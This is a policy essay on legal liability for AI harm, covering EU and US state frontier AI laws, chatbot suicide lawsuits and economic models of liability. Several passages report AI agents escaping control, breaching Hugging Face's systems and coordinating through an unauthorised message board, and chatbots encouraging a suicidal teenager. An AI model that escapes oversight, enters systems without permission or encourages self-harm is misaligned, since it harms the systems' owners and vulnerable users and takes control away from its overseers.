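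The directive also makes foreign developers easier to sue. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that if the manufacturer is outside the EU, an importer or authorised representative inside it can also be liable. Victims have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The outer limit is ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear.

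The directive leaves out many losses:

- companies and public bodies cannot claim, because the right belongs only to natural persons;
- it does not cover property or data used only for professional purposes;
- it does not cover money lost without injury or damage, so ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a customer whose AI agent wastes money has no claim under it;
- discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough on their own, though medically recognised psychological harm is.

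After an attack on a hospital, the patients could therefore sue under the directive but the hospital could not. Even for the patients, it might be hard to establish that the model was defective. A hacker's involvement does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when the hacker exploits a weakness in the manufacturer's own product, but here the model may have worked as intended and helped a criminal attack somebody else's network. A court would have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect a model to refuse to help with an attack. The developer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that some countries restrict.

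The directive does not cover free open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so the old law still governs models released before then, unless a later update changes them substantially.

Member states had until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many were slow. By late October Germany had taken significant steps while Spain was at an early stage, according to The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Ireland, where several American technology companies have their European headquarters, had published no draft law by 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against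 a private company. Its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for the delay.

Italy has gone further on AI. A decree in force since 30 September gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liable party's insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. The first two provisions closely resemble the directive the Commission withdrew. A patient in Milan may now have better legal means of pursuing a claim than one in Madrid, the kind of difference EU-wide rules were supposed to prevent.

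### How soft the code really is

There is a good argument that the code is soft law in name only. A company that refuses to sign still has the duties the code explains, and the safest way to meet them is to do what the code says. Officials have begun to treat the code and the legal duties as the same thing. Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 requires testing, but the expectation that outsiders do it comes from the code, which allows exceptions. If the AI Office applies the commissioner's version to everyone, Meta will be following a good part of the code without having signed it.

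Critics, however, doubt that the Commission can check what companies tell it. Before the Commission's powers began, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. In an open letter in November, Pour Demain and two other groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The groups have long campaigned for stricter rules, but Virkkunen's remark about learning of incidents from the press supports their complaint.

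A shortage of staff also forces the Commission to choose which risks to focus on. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who feared that officials would devote all their resources to cyberattacks and loss of control and neglect fundamental rights. That might be the right choice for frontier safety, but it would leave other people whom the Act protects with a weak regulator and no clear right to sue.

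Slow enforcement is another weakness. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and fined the company 120 million euros two years later. Developers replace their leading models several times in that period. A fine may still deter the next breach, but only an early order or a binding commitment could change how a company handles the model that caused the problem.

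Pressure from Washington may affect enforcement more than staffing or speed. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned that the Trump administration could treat enforcement as an attack on American business, as it had with other EU digital laws. Developers may also doubt that the Commission would use its strongest sanction, withdrawing a model from the market, because European companies depend on the leading models.

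On the evidence so far, the EU's arrangement works as hard law when the Commission wants answers from companies, but its power to change their conduct is untested. Every company answered the first requests, which guidance alone did not achieve in Japan, and the Commission moved from general questions to specific ones within about three months. It has not yet shown publicly that it has evaluated a frontier model itself or made a developer change one. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would pressure both companies to offer binding commitments, for example on how they isolate agents during tests. The Commission could accept such commitments without first winning the argument over the research exemption.

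## American laws that only public officials can enforce

The European Commission alone imposes the EU's fines on frontier developers. The US Congress has passed no comparable law, but California, New York and Illinois have given their attorneys general a similar role. All three states require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but none of their laws expressly lets an injured person sue over a breach.

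### What the three laws require

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the laws share a template. Each covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold South Korea uses. Most duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

California's *SB 53* (2025) set the pattern for later laws of this kind. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights, use outside assessors and manage the risks of running their own models internally. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the results. They must also send state officials a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.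 They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

A large developer must also follow its own framework, and the state can penalise it for failing to. This gives legal force to promises like the ones companies made at the Seoul summit. But the company still writes the promises, and it can weaken them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore legally drop a pledge like Anthropic's promise to pause.

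| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | Same as New York |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
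| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | None | Yes |

The state laws differ in how they word their limits on lawsuits. In California, a civil penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is more explicit, stating that nothing in it may be read to "establish, authorize or create a private right of action associated with violations". According to the official summary reproduced in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Illinois law "clarifies that no private right of action is created". California and New York expressly preserve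 remedies under other laws, so ordinary tort claims remain possible there.

California makes an exception for employees responsible for managing critical safety risks. They can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, and can recover legal fees if they win. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Illinois also protects such employees, partly by amending its general whistleblower law. New York employees have to rely on the state's ordinary labour law.

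The penalties are small by European standards. The $1 million cap equals about 17 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and about a minute and a half for Alphabet. The cap applies to each violation, so a developer that repeatedly ignored its framework could owe more. But a large developer would probably worry more about the lawsuit itself and the publicity than about the penalty.

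### The audit in Illinois

Of the three, only Illinois requires an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying.

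The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. This improves on the White House accord, under which an auditor can tell only the company's board. But the auditor assesses whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate, so a company that promises little in its framework could pass easily.

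### Incidents the laws miss

Officials will learn less from the incident reports than the short deadlines suggest, because all three laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if somebody dies or is injured. A developer must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", but that term covers only risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

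The hypothetical hospital attack might not qualify, no matter how many patients it harmed. If a criminal asked a model for code and then ran the attack himself, a human would have been in charge throughout, and the definition does not include helping a human hacker.

OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal would probably not have qualified either, because nobody was hurt. One category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to this category, since the agents used an unauthorised message board, but a lawyer for the developer could raise many objections.

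The narrow definition resulted partly from bargaining. An analysis of late changes to SB 53 by the California Legislature lists the decision to count some kinds of incident only if they caused harm. As a result, the law often requires a report only after somebody is hurt, although it was meant to give early warning of disasters.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature had passed a much stronger bill in 2024. SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable disasters, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Breaches that caused harm or an imminent threat could have brought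 penalties of up to 10 per cent of the value of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later breaches.

Only public officials could have enforced these safety duties. The attorney general could have sought damages and court orders to stop dangerous conduct. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Jason Kwon of OpenAI argued that AI safety was a matter for federal law and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Other opponents feared that a statutory duty of care would lead to lawsuits. Wiener replied that developers could already be sued for negligence under general law.

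Anthropic took a more unusual position in July 2024, when it asked legislators to remove most enforcement before any harm occurred and instead hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. The quality of a company's safety plan would help decide whether it had been careful. This proposal would have relied heavily on liability, which is weakest for the largest disasters. Legislators accepted some of Anthropic's changes, and it then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

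Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a test based on a model's size ignored how the model was used and could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, kept a size test but dropped SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, but the two also differ in kind, because SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how it manages danger and to do what it said it would, but lets it release a model that others consider dangerous.

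Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that they removed a requirement for annual independent audits starting in 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and made risk assessments of internal models confidential. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed, while technology trade groups continued to oppose it.

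### New York's compromise

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *Guide to the RAISE Act* lists the bill's maximum fines as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says developers would also have had to publish the findings of an annual audit.

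Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its entire text with California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a version that copied much of SB 53 but kept the 72-hour deadline. This version dropped the ban on risky releases, the audit and the whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of the original amounts.

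New York kept some powers that California lacks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, explains that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules, including further reporting requirements. Large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's costs, so oversight does not depend entirely on the general budget. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file.

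Illinois then restored the audit. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), little more than three months after Hochul signed the final New York text. The bill had passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that only the attorney general can enforce it. Stricter rules could evidently win almost unanimous support, at least when they did not allow private lawsuits.

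### Why private suits were missing from the start

Legislators do not seem to have dropped a private right to sue from the bills during these negotiations. The RAISE Act already ruled one out when it first passed, and the summer 2025 drafts of SB 53 gave enforcement to the attorney general. Sponsors who knew a governor might veto their bill had good reason to leave out the provision that business groups resist most.

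Californians had argued about private suits before. The state's 2018 privacy act lets people sue over certain data breaches but not over most other violations. Xavier Becerra, then attorney general, warned legislators that without broader private suits his office would need far more resources. Consumer groups and trial lawyers generally make the same argument. A 2019 bill to extend the right to sue failed after the California Chamber of Commerce campaigned against it. Business groups feared that lawyers would bring expensive cases over technical violations that had harmed nobody.

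Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots that does allow private suits, letting injured users claim at least $1,000 per violation. A reasonable explanation for the difference is that a chatbot that breaks the rules has an identifiable user, whereas a missing transparency report harms nobody in particular, and thousands of people might sue over it. But this explanation does not cover a developer that injures someone by ignoring its own framework. Legislators could have allowed only people with physical injuries to sue, which would have avoided most suits over technical violations.

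### Trading lawsuits for certification

Dean Ball, an American policy writer who later worked in the Trump White House, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary. Developers that joined and met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims when users misused their models, but could still face claims under civil rights and consumer protection law.

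Ball thinks an ordinary regulator would adapt too slowly. Competing private bodies could try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They would examine the whole company rather than a single model, because a model may change almost every week. They could also let rival developers exchange safety information with less antitrust risk, which matters more in practice since plaintiffs began suing over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

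The obvious objection to the safe harbour is that it removes the incentive liability provides. In the hospital case, a criminal misused the model, so the hospital would lose its claim against a certified developer and could sue only the criminal, who might have no money. The developer would also have less reason to fix a danger that its certifier had overlooked. Private certifiers may also be tempted to be lenient to win developers' business.

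Ball anticipated a race to the bottom. In his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, he wrote that the protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, and that the government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence. These limits would help, but ordinary carelessness would still be protected, and the government would have to notice that a certifier was failing before it could revoke the licence.

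Like any safe harbour, the proposal also attracts only developers that fear lawsuits, and injured people give up more when such claims succeed more often. Better certifiers would not solve this problem. Giving up those claims in exchange for inspections makes most sense if the inspections prevent much more harm than the threat of damages would, and nobody has yet tested that for frontier AI.

### What California did with the idea

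California considered a version of this exchange in SB 813. The bill, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have created a certification scheme and given certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill.

Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026, but the final law no longer seems to include the defence. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney describes it as a voluntary framework under which independent verification organisations will assess AI systems from 1 January. In an analysis, the California State Assembly calls these organisations "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system exceeds the minimum legal requirements. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it, which suggests that it no longer protected developers from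 lawsuits.

Newsom signed AB 1405 the same day. According to CIO Dive, the law creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The registry could make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly but unqualified firm.

Without the defence, a developer has less reason to volunteer for verification. It might still do so to reassure customers, or to show a jury that it had been careful. Using verification as evidence in this way is fairer to injured people than a safe harbour, because the jury can also hear what the verifier missed.

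### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, so officials there cannot enforce them yet.

In an early complaint under the California law, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and blamed ambiguous wording in the framework. The attorney general's office told *Fortune* that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The disclosure rules helped the group compare OpenAI's published promises with its published account of the model, but the group could not take the dispute to court itself.

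An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The commission can demand documents. Under its general law against unfair or deceptive practices, it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company disobeys. Individuals cannot sue under that law either, so enforcement again depends on whether a public body chooses to act. The commission's chairman also helps lead President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and Trump, who has ruled out new AI regulation, may not want an aggressive case.

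### Federal efforts to displace state law

The federal government might take away even the attorneys general's powers. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to use federal broadband funding to pressure states. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal rule or a court decision. Congress has not passed a general ban on state AI laws.

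The administration's position has become less predictable since then. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, considers the Illinois law more burdensome than the White House seems to want state laws to be, but after Trump's June order on AI security, it is not sure that the federal government will challenge the law. Challenging a law on incident reports would also be politically awkward after AI agents escaped during the summer.

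California's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are equivalent to the state's or stricter, and developers can then choose to follow it instead. A developer that makes this choice and fails to meet the federal standard violates California law. The state could therefore enforce a voluntary federal guideline, but the federal practices of October 2026 probably aren't strict enough to qualify.

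SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The federal government could therefore limit the law slightly without legislation, for instance through secrecy terms in a contract for classified work. A federal ban on such state laws would limit them far more. If Congress replaced them with only the White House accord, no official could use them to penalise a developer for ignoring its own safety framework.

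### If the attorney general does not act

An outsider who wants an attorney general to act must first know that something went wrong. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states, and the annual public reports will contain only anonymised totals. Anyone, including a hospital, can send a report to California's emergency services office, but the office cannot seek a penalty. Courts rarely order a prosecutor to bring a case.

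From January, if one of the three attorneys general fails to act, the others can partly compensate, because the same developers operate in all three states and will publish similar documents. All three are elected, so voters can punish an official who ignores a scandal. But a missing risk assessment is unlikely to decide how people vote, and an attorney general with a limited budget may prefer cases that return money to thousands of consumers. Employees can supply evidence and sue over retaliation, but they cannot use those suits to make the developer follow its framework.

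California's Unfair Competition Law may offer another route. It applies to "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", as the California Attorney General summarises it. Private people who have lost money or property through such a practice can ask a court to stop it and return what the company took from them, but they cannot claim damages. California courts have often allowed these suits even when the underlying statute gave no private right of action.

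SB 53 reserves only civil penalty suits for the attorney general, and it preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law". California's privacy act, by contrast, expressly prevents people from using most violations of it to sue under other laws. A hospital could therefore argue that a developer's failure to follow its framework was an unlawful business practice. The hospital would have to show that the failure caused its loss, and a court might still decide that legislators meant to leave the whole subject to the attorney general. New York's express sentence on private rights of action would make a similar argument much harder there.

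## Lawsuits over chatbot harm and what they could do about larger risks

People injured by AI do not need a right to sue under SB 53 or the RAISE Act if a court will hear their claims under general law. Since October 2024, families have sued chatbot developers for negligence and defective design, mostly over suicides and mental illness. Each case concerns one or a few victims, far fewer than in the disasters the state laws are meant to prevent. But these cases are the best evidence so far of how private lawsuits can affect an AI developer. Since September 2026, plaintiffs have also sued over escaped agents.

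### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets users design chatbots that imitate celebrities or fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to one named after a character from *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that the app had drawn him away from his family, and that the company had not warned her or helped him when he mentioned harming himself. Court documents describe the chatbot encouraging him to "come home" to it just before he died, according to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026).

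Garcia's lawyers treated the app as a badly designed product. Product liability is often strict in the United States, as it is in the EU, but it covers products and not services. The company replied that its chatbot was a service. It also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's messages.

In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead. Moody's explains in *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* that she separated the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, from the ideas its characters expressed, and allowed product claims about the design. She also let the company assert its users' free-speech right to receive the messages, but was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

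Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats it as a finding that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* considers the question still open. Mondaq's reading is safer, because at that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Even so, the ruling allowed her lawyers to keep demanding evidence and kept Google, which could pay far more than a start-up, in the case.

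In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* quotes the filing's phrase, a "mediated settlement in principle". Mediators also helped settle the Minamata claims in 1959, but those families, unlike Garcia, had no lawsuit under way and no court ruling behind them. The terms of the 2026 settlement are confidential, so other families cannot learn what the companies paid, and no public trial tested what the companies had known about the danger.

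### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, and in August they sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had given their son information about suicide methods and encouraged his worst thoughts, and that OpenAI had released the model, GPT-4o, without enough testing. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

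In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI attributed the harm to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It also said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". If the court agreed, the strict product liability claims would fail, but the negligence claims could survive because a company can provide a service carelessly. The EU's new product liability rules avoid this argument by treating software as a product.

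The Raines started with more evidence than the hypothetical hospital would have, because they already had the chat logs, but they lacked proof of what OpenAI knew before the release. Some of that evidence was public, and in October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its published instructions on conversations about self-harm in the year before Adam died. Discovery can also burden the people who sue. The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had asked the family for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial service.

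California's courts combined Raine with eleven other cases in early 2026. Five of the eight cases in the original request concerned deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) and its partners filed four more suits on 14 October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. As of early December, more than fifteen months after the Raines sued, the court does not appear to have ruled on the merits of their case or set a trial date.

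A social media case in California has gone further. A jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a girl through addictive design, and on 9 June 2026 the judge upheld the verdict, though Meta expects to win on appeal. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that the judge, like the one in Garcia, distinguished between harmful design and harmful content. That distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the conversation is both the product and the content. But chatbot developers have a weaker claim to Section 230, the American law that shields online companies from liability for what other people post, because a chatbot writes its own replies.

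### What changed after the suits

Both companies changed their products while the cases were pending. All the changes in the table came after Garcia or the Raines sued, but most had other possible causes.

| Date | Company | Change | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Messages pointing users to a suicide helpline; tighter limits for minors | Press coverage of Setzer's death |
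| December 2024 | Character.AI | A separate model for teenagers | A new suit and a state investigation in Texas |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls | A Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a Senate hearing |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s | The same inquiry, a new California law and a bill in Congress |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates whether a user is a minor | Pressure from regulators and legislators |
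| February 2026 | OpenAI | Withdrawal of GPT-4o from the consumer app | Newer models and few remaining users |

The link between lawsuits and product changes is clearest for OpenAI's parental controls, which the company promised on the day the Raines sued and released about a month later. It is weakest for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had tried to retire three weeks before the suit and brought back when users complained.

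Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat was the most expensive change, because the company gave up its main feature for a group of devoted users. It announced the ban a year after Garcia sued and sixteen days after Governor Newsom signed California's law on companion chatbots. The lawsuits might have contributed to that law too. The Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) links the suits to closer scrutiny by lawmakers, and Garcia and Adam Raine's father both testified before the Senate. Like the pollution victims in Japan, these families put pressure on the companies through legislators as well as judges. It's therefore impossible to say how much of the change came from fear of damages alone, but several causes in the last column might have been weaker without the suits.

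American evidence rules make it less risky for a company to improve a product's safety after an injury. In federal court, a plaintiff generally cannot use the later improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective or that the company was negligent. California's courts give companies less protection in strict product liability cases.

### Suits over escaped agents

Within three months of the attack on Hugging Face, on 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco, accusing it of breaking California's computer crime law. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies on a Californian law, in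 force since January, that stops developers from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. That law does not itself make OpenAI liable, and LASST must still prove that the company knowingly accessed the computers or caused the access. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

LASST's more immediate problem is showing that it has the right to sue. The computer crime law mainly lets the owners of affected computers sue, and Hugging Face has not joined the case. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST is therefore suing under the Unfair Competition Law, arguing that it had to spend staff time and money on the incident. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* describes this as diverting resources to educate regulators and the public. The theory gets some support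 from a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that let a doctors' association sue an insurer under this law after its staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. But educating the public about AI danger is close to LASST's purpose, so a judge may doubt that the incident diverted its resources.

LASST wants a court order that would stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and it wants the company to change how it develops its models. Such an order would do more for safety than damages covering a few weeks of staff time.

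Public officials have more secure standing. In August, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) announced that 15 states had jointly demanded answers about the breach. On 14 October, eight states, including Iowa, filed separate suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the suits mostly concern harm to children and false claims of safety, but also cite the Hugging Face attack. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents.

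California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the escaped agents on 16 November. He sued under general law, accusing the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports his allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. He also alleges that the 20 September training run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected that an agent had escaped. No court has tested either claim.

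If the difference between 27 and 80 is accurate, state investigators learned more than the public could from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures. The penalties are small. Each of the two defendants would pay $2,500 per violation, or $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation. Bonta is also asking for a court order, which OpenAI would have much more reason to fear.

### When lawsuits work better than rules

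In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained why societies leave some dangers to lawsuits and regulate others in advance. Lawsuits can make a company take precautions by charging it for harm, and regulation can do so by ordering it to act. Shavell identified four considerations that determine which works better.

The first consideration in choosing between liability and regulation is who knows more about the risks. If a company understands them better than officials do, liability is attractive because it lets the company choose its own precautions, whereas officials may require too much or too little. The second is whether the company could pay for the worst harm it might cause. If it couldn't, part of that harm would cost it nothing. The third is that injured people may never sue, because they can't identify who harmed them, the harm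 appears years later, or it is spread thinly over many people. The last is administrative cost. Lawsuits arise only after harm, while regulators have to supervise every company continuously, including those that never hurt anybody.

Liability suits the chatbot cases reasonably well. Developers know how their models behave, the families can identify the product and often hold the transcripts, and a large company can pay for one death or even several hundred. But even in these cases, some developers may be unable to pay. Character.AI, valued at $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a filing that lists "potential litigation related liabilities" among the causes, alongside high costs. The company hoped to sell itself by the end of the year and would otherwise close its platform (Los Angeles Times,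 *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*, 2026). Anyone it injured who has not yet settled may have to wait with its other creditors. They may still be able to pursue Google, which made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI in 2024 and rehired its founders (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026).

Three of Shavell's considerations support regulation for catastrophic risks: no developer could pay for the worst outcomes, victims may not know whom to sue, and there are few frontier developers to supervise. The main argument for liability is still that developers know more than regulators, since they see their own test results first. Government testing and compulsory reports can narrow that gap but probably not close it.

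### A worthwhile precaution that the company skips

Suppose a developer's model has a 0.10 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $20 million a year would cut that chance to 0.05 per cent, avoiding $50 million of expected harm a year (0.05 per cent of $100 billion). Society would gain a net $30 million a year, so the developer should take the precaution.

A developer with only $20 billion could not lose more than that, so the precaution would reduce its expected payments by 0.05 per cent of $20 billion, or $10 million a year. Spending $20 million to save $10 million would not be worthwhile for its shareholders. The precaution pays for itself only if the company expects to lose at least $40 billion in a disaster.

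Uncertainty about lawsuits has a similar effect. If victims have only a 30 per cent chance of suing successfully, even a company that could pay the full $100 billion expects to save just $15 million.

| Company could pay | Chance of a successful suit | Expected saving per year | Buys the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | $50 million | Yes |
| $100 billion | 30% | $15 million | No |
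| $50 billion | 100% | $25 million | Yes |
| $20 billion | 100% | $10 million | No |

The example exaggerates by assuming that the people in charge care only about money. Executives may not want to kill anyone, and a disaster could kill them too. But the example may also overstate how much the company could pay victims. An AI company's value lies largely in investors' expectations, which would collapse after a disaster, leaving less money for victims than its share price had suggested.

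A regulator could order the precaution, but it would have to know that the precaution existed and what it cost. If officials required something equally effective that cost $80 million, society would lose $30 million a year. Shavell therefore favoured combining regulation with liability in many cases. The state sets a minimum that every company must meet, and the prospect of liability encourages companies that know of further dangers to do more.

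### Making companies pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, thinks courts could solve much of the problem that developers could never pay for a catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes charging them for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When an accident does limited harm but shows that something far worse could have followed, he would let courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to reflect the larger harm the developer risked. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases. He would also have courts treat frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that victims need not prove carelessness.

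His idea applies to the $20 billion developer. The disaster would leave $80 billion of harm unpaid, which at a yearly chance of 0.10 per cent is an expected $80 million a year. If near misses from the same weakness have a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, punitive damages of $8 billion per near miss would make the company bear that $80 million. If the precaution also halves the chance of near misses, the company saves $40 million a year in expected punitive damages, plus the original $10 million, which gives it good reason to spend the $20 million.

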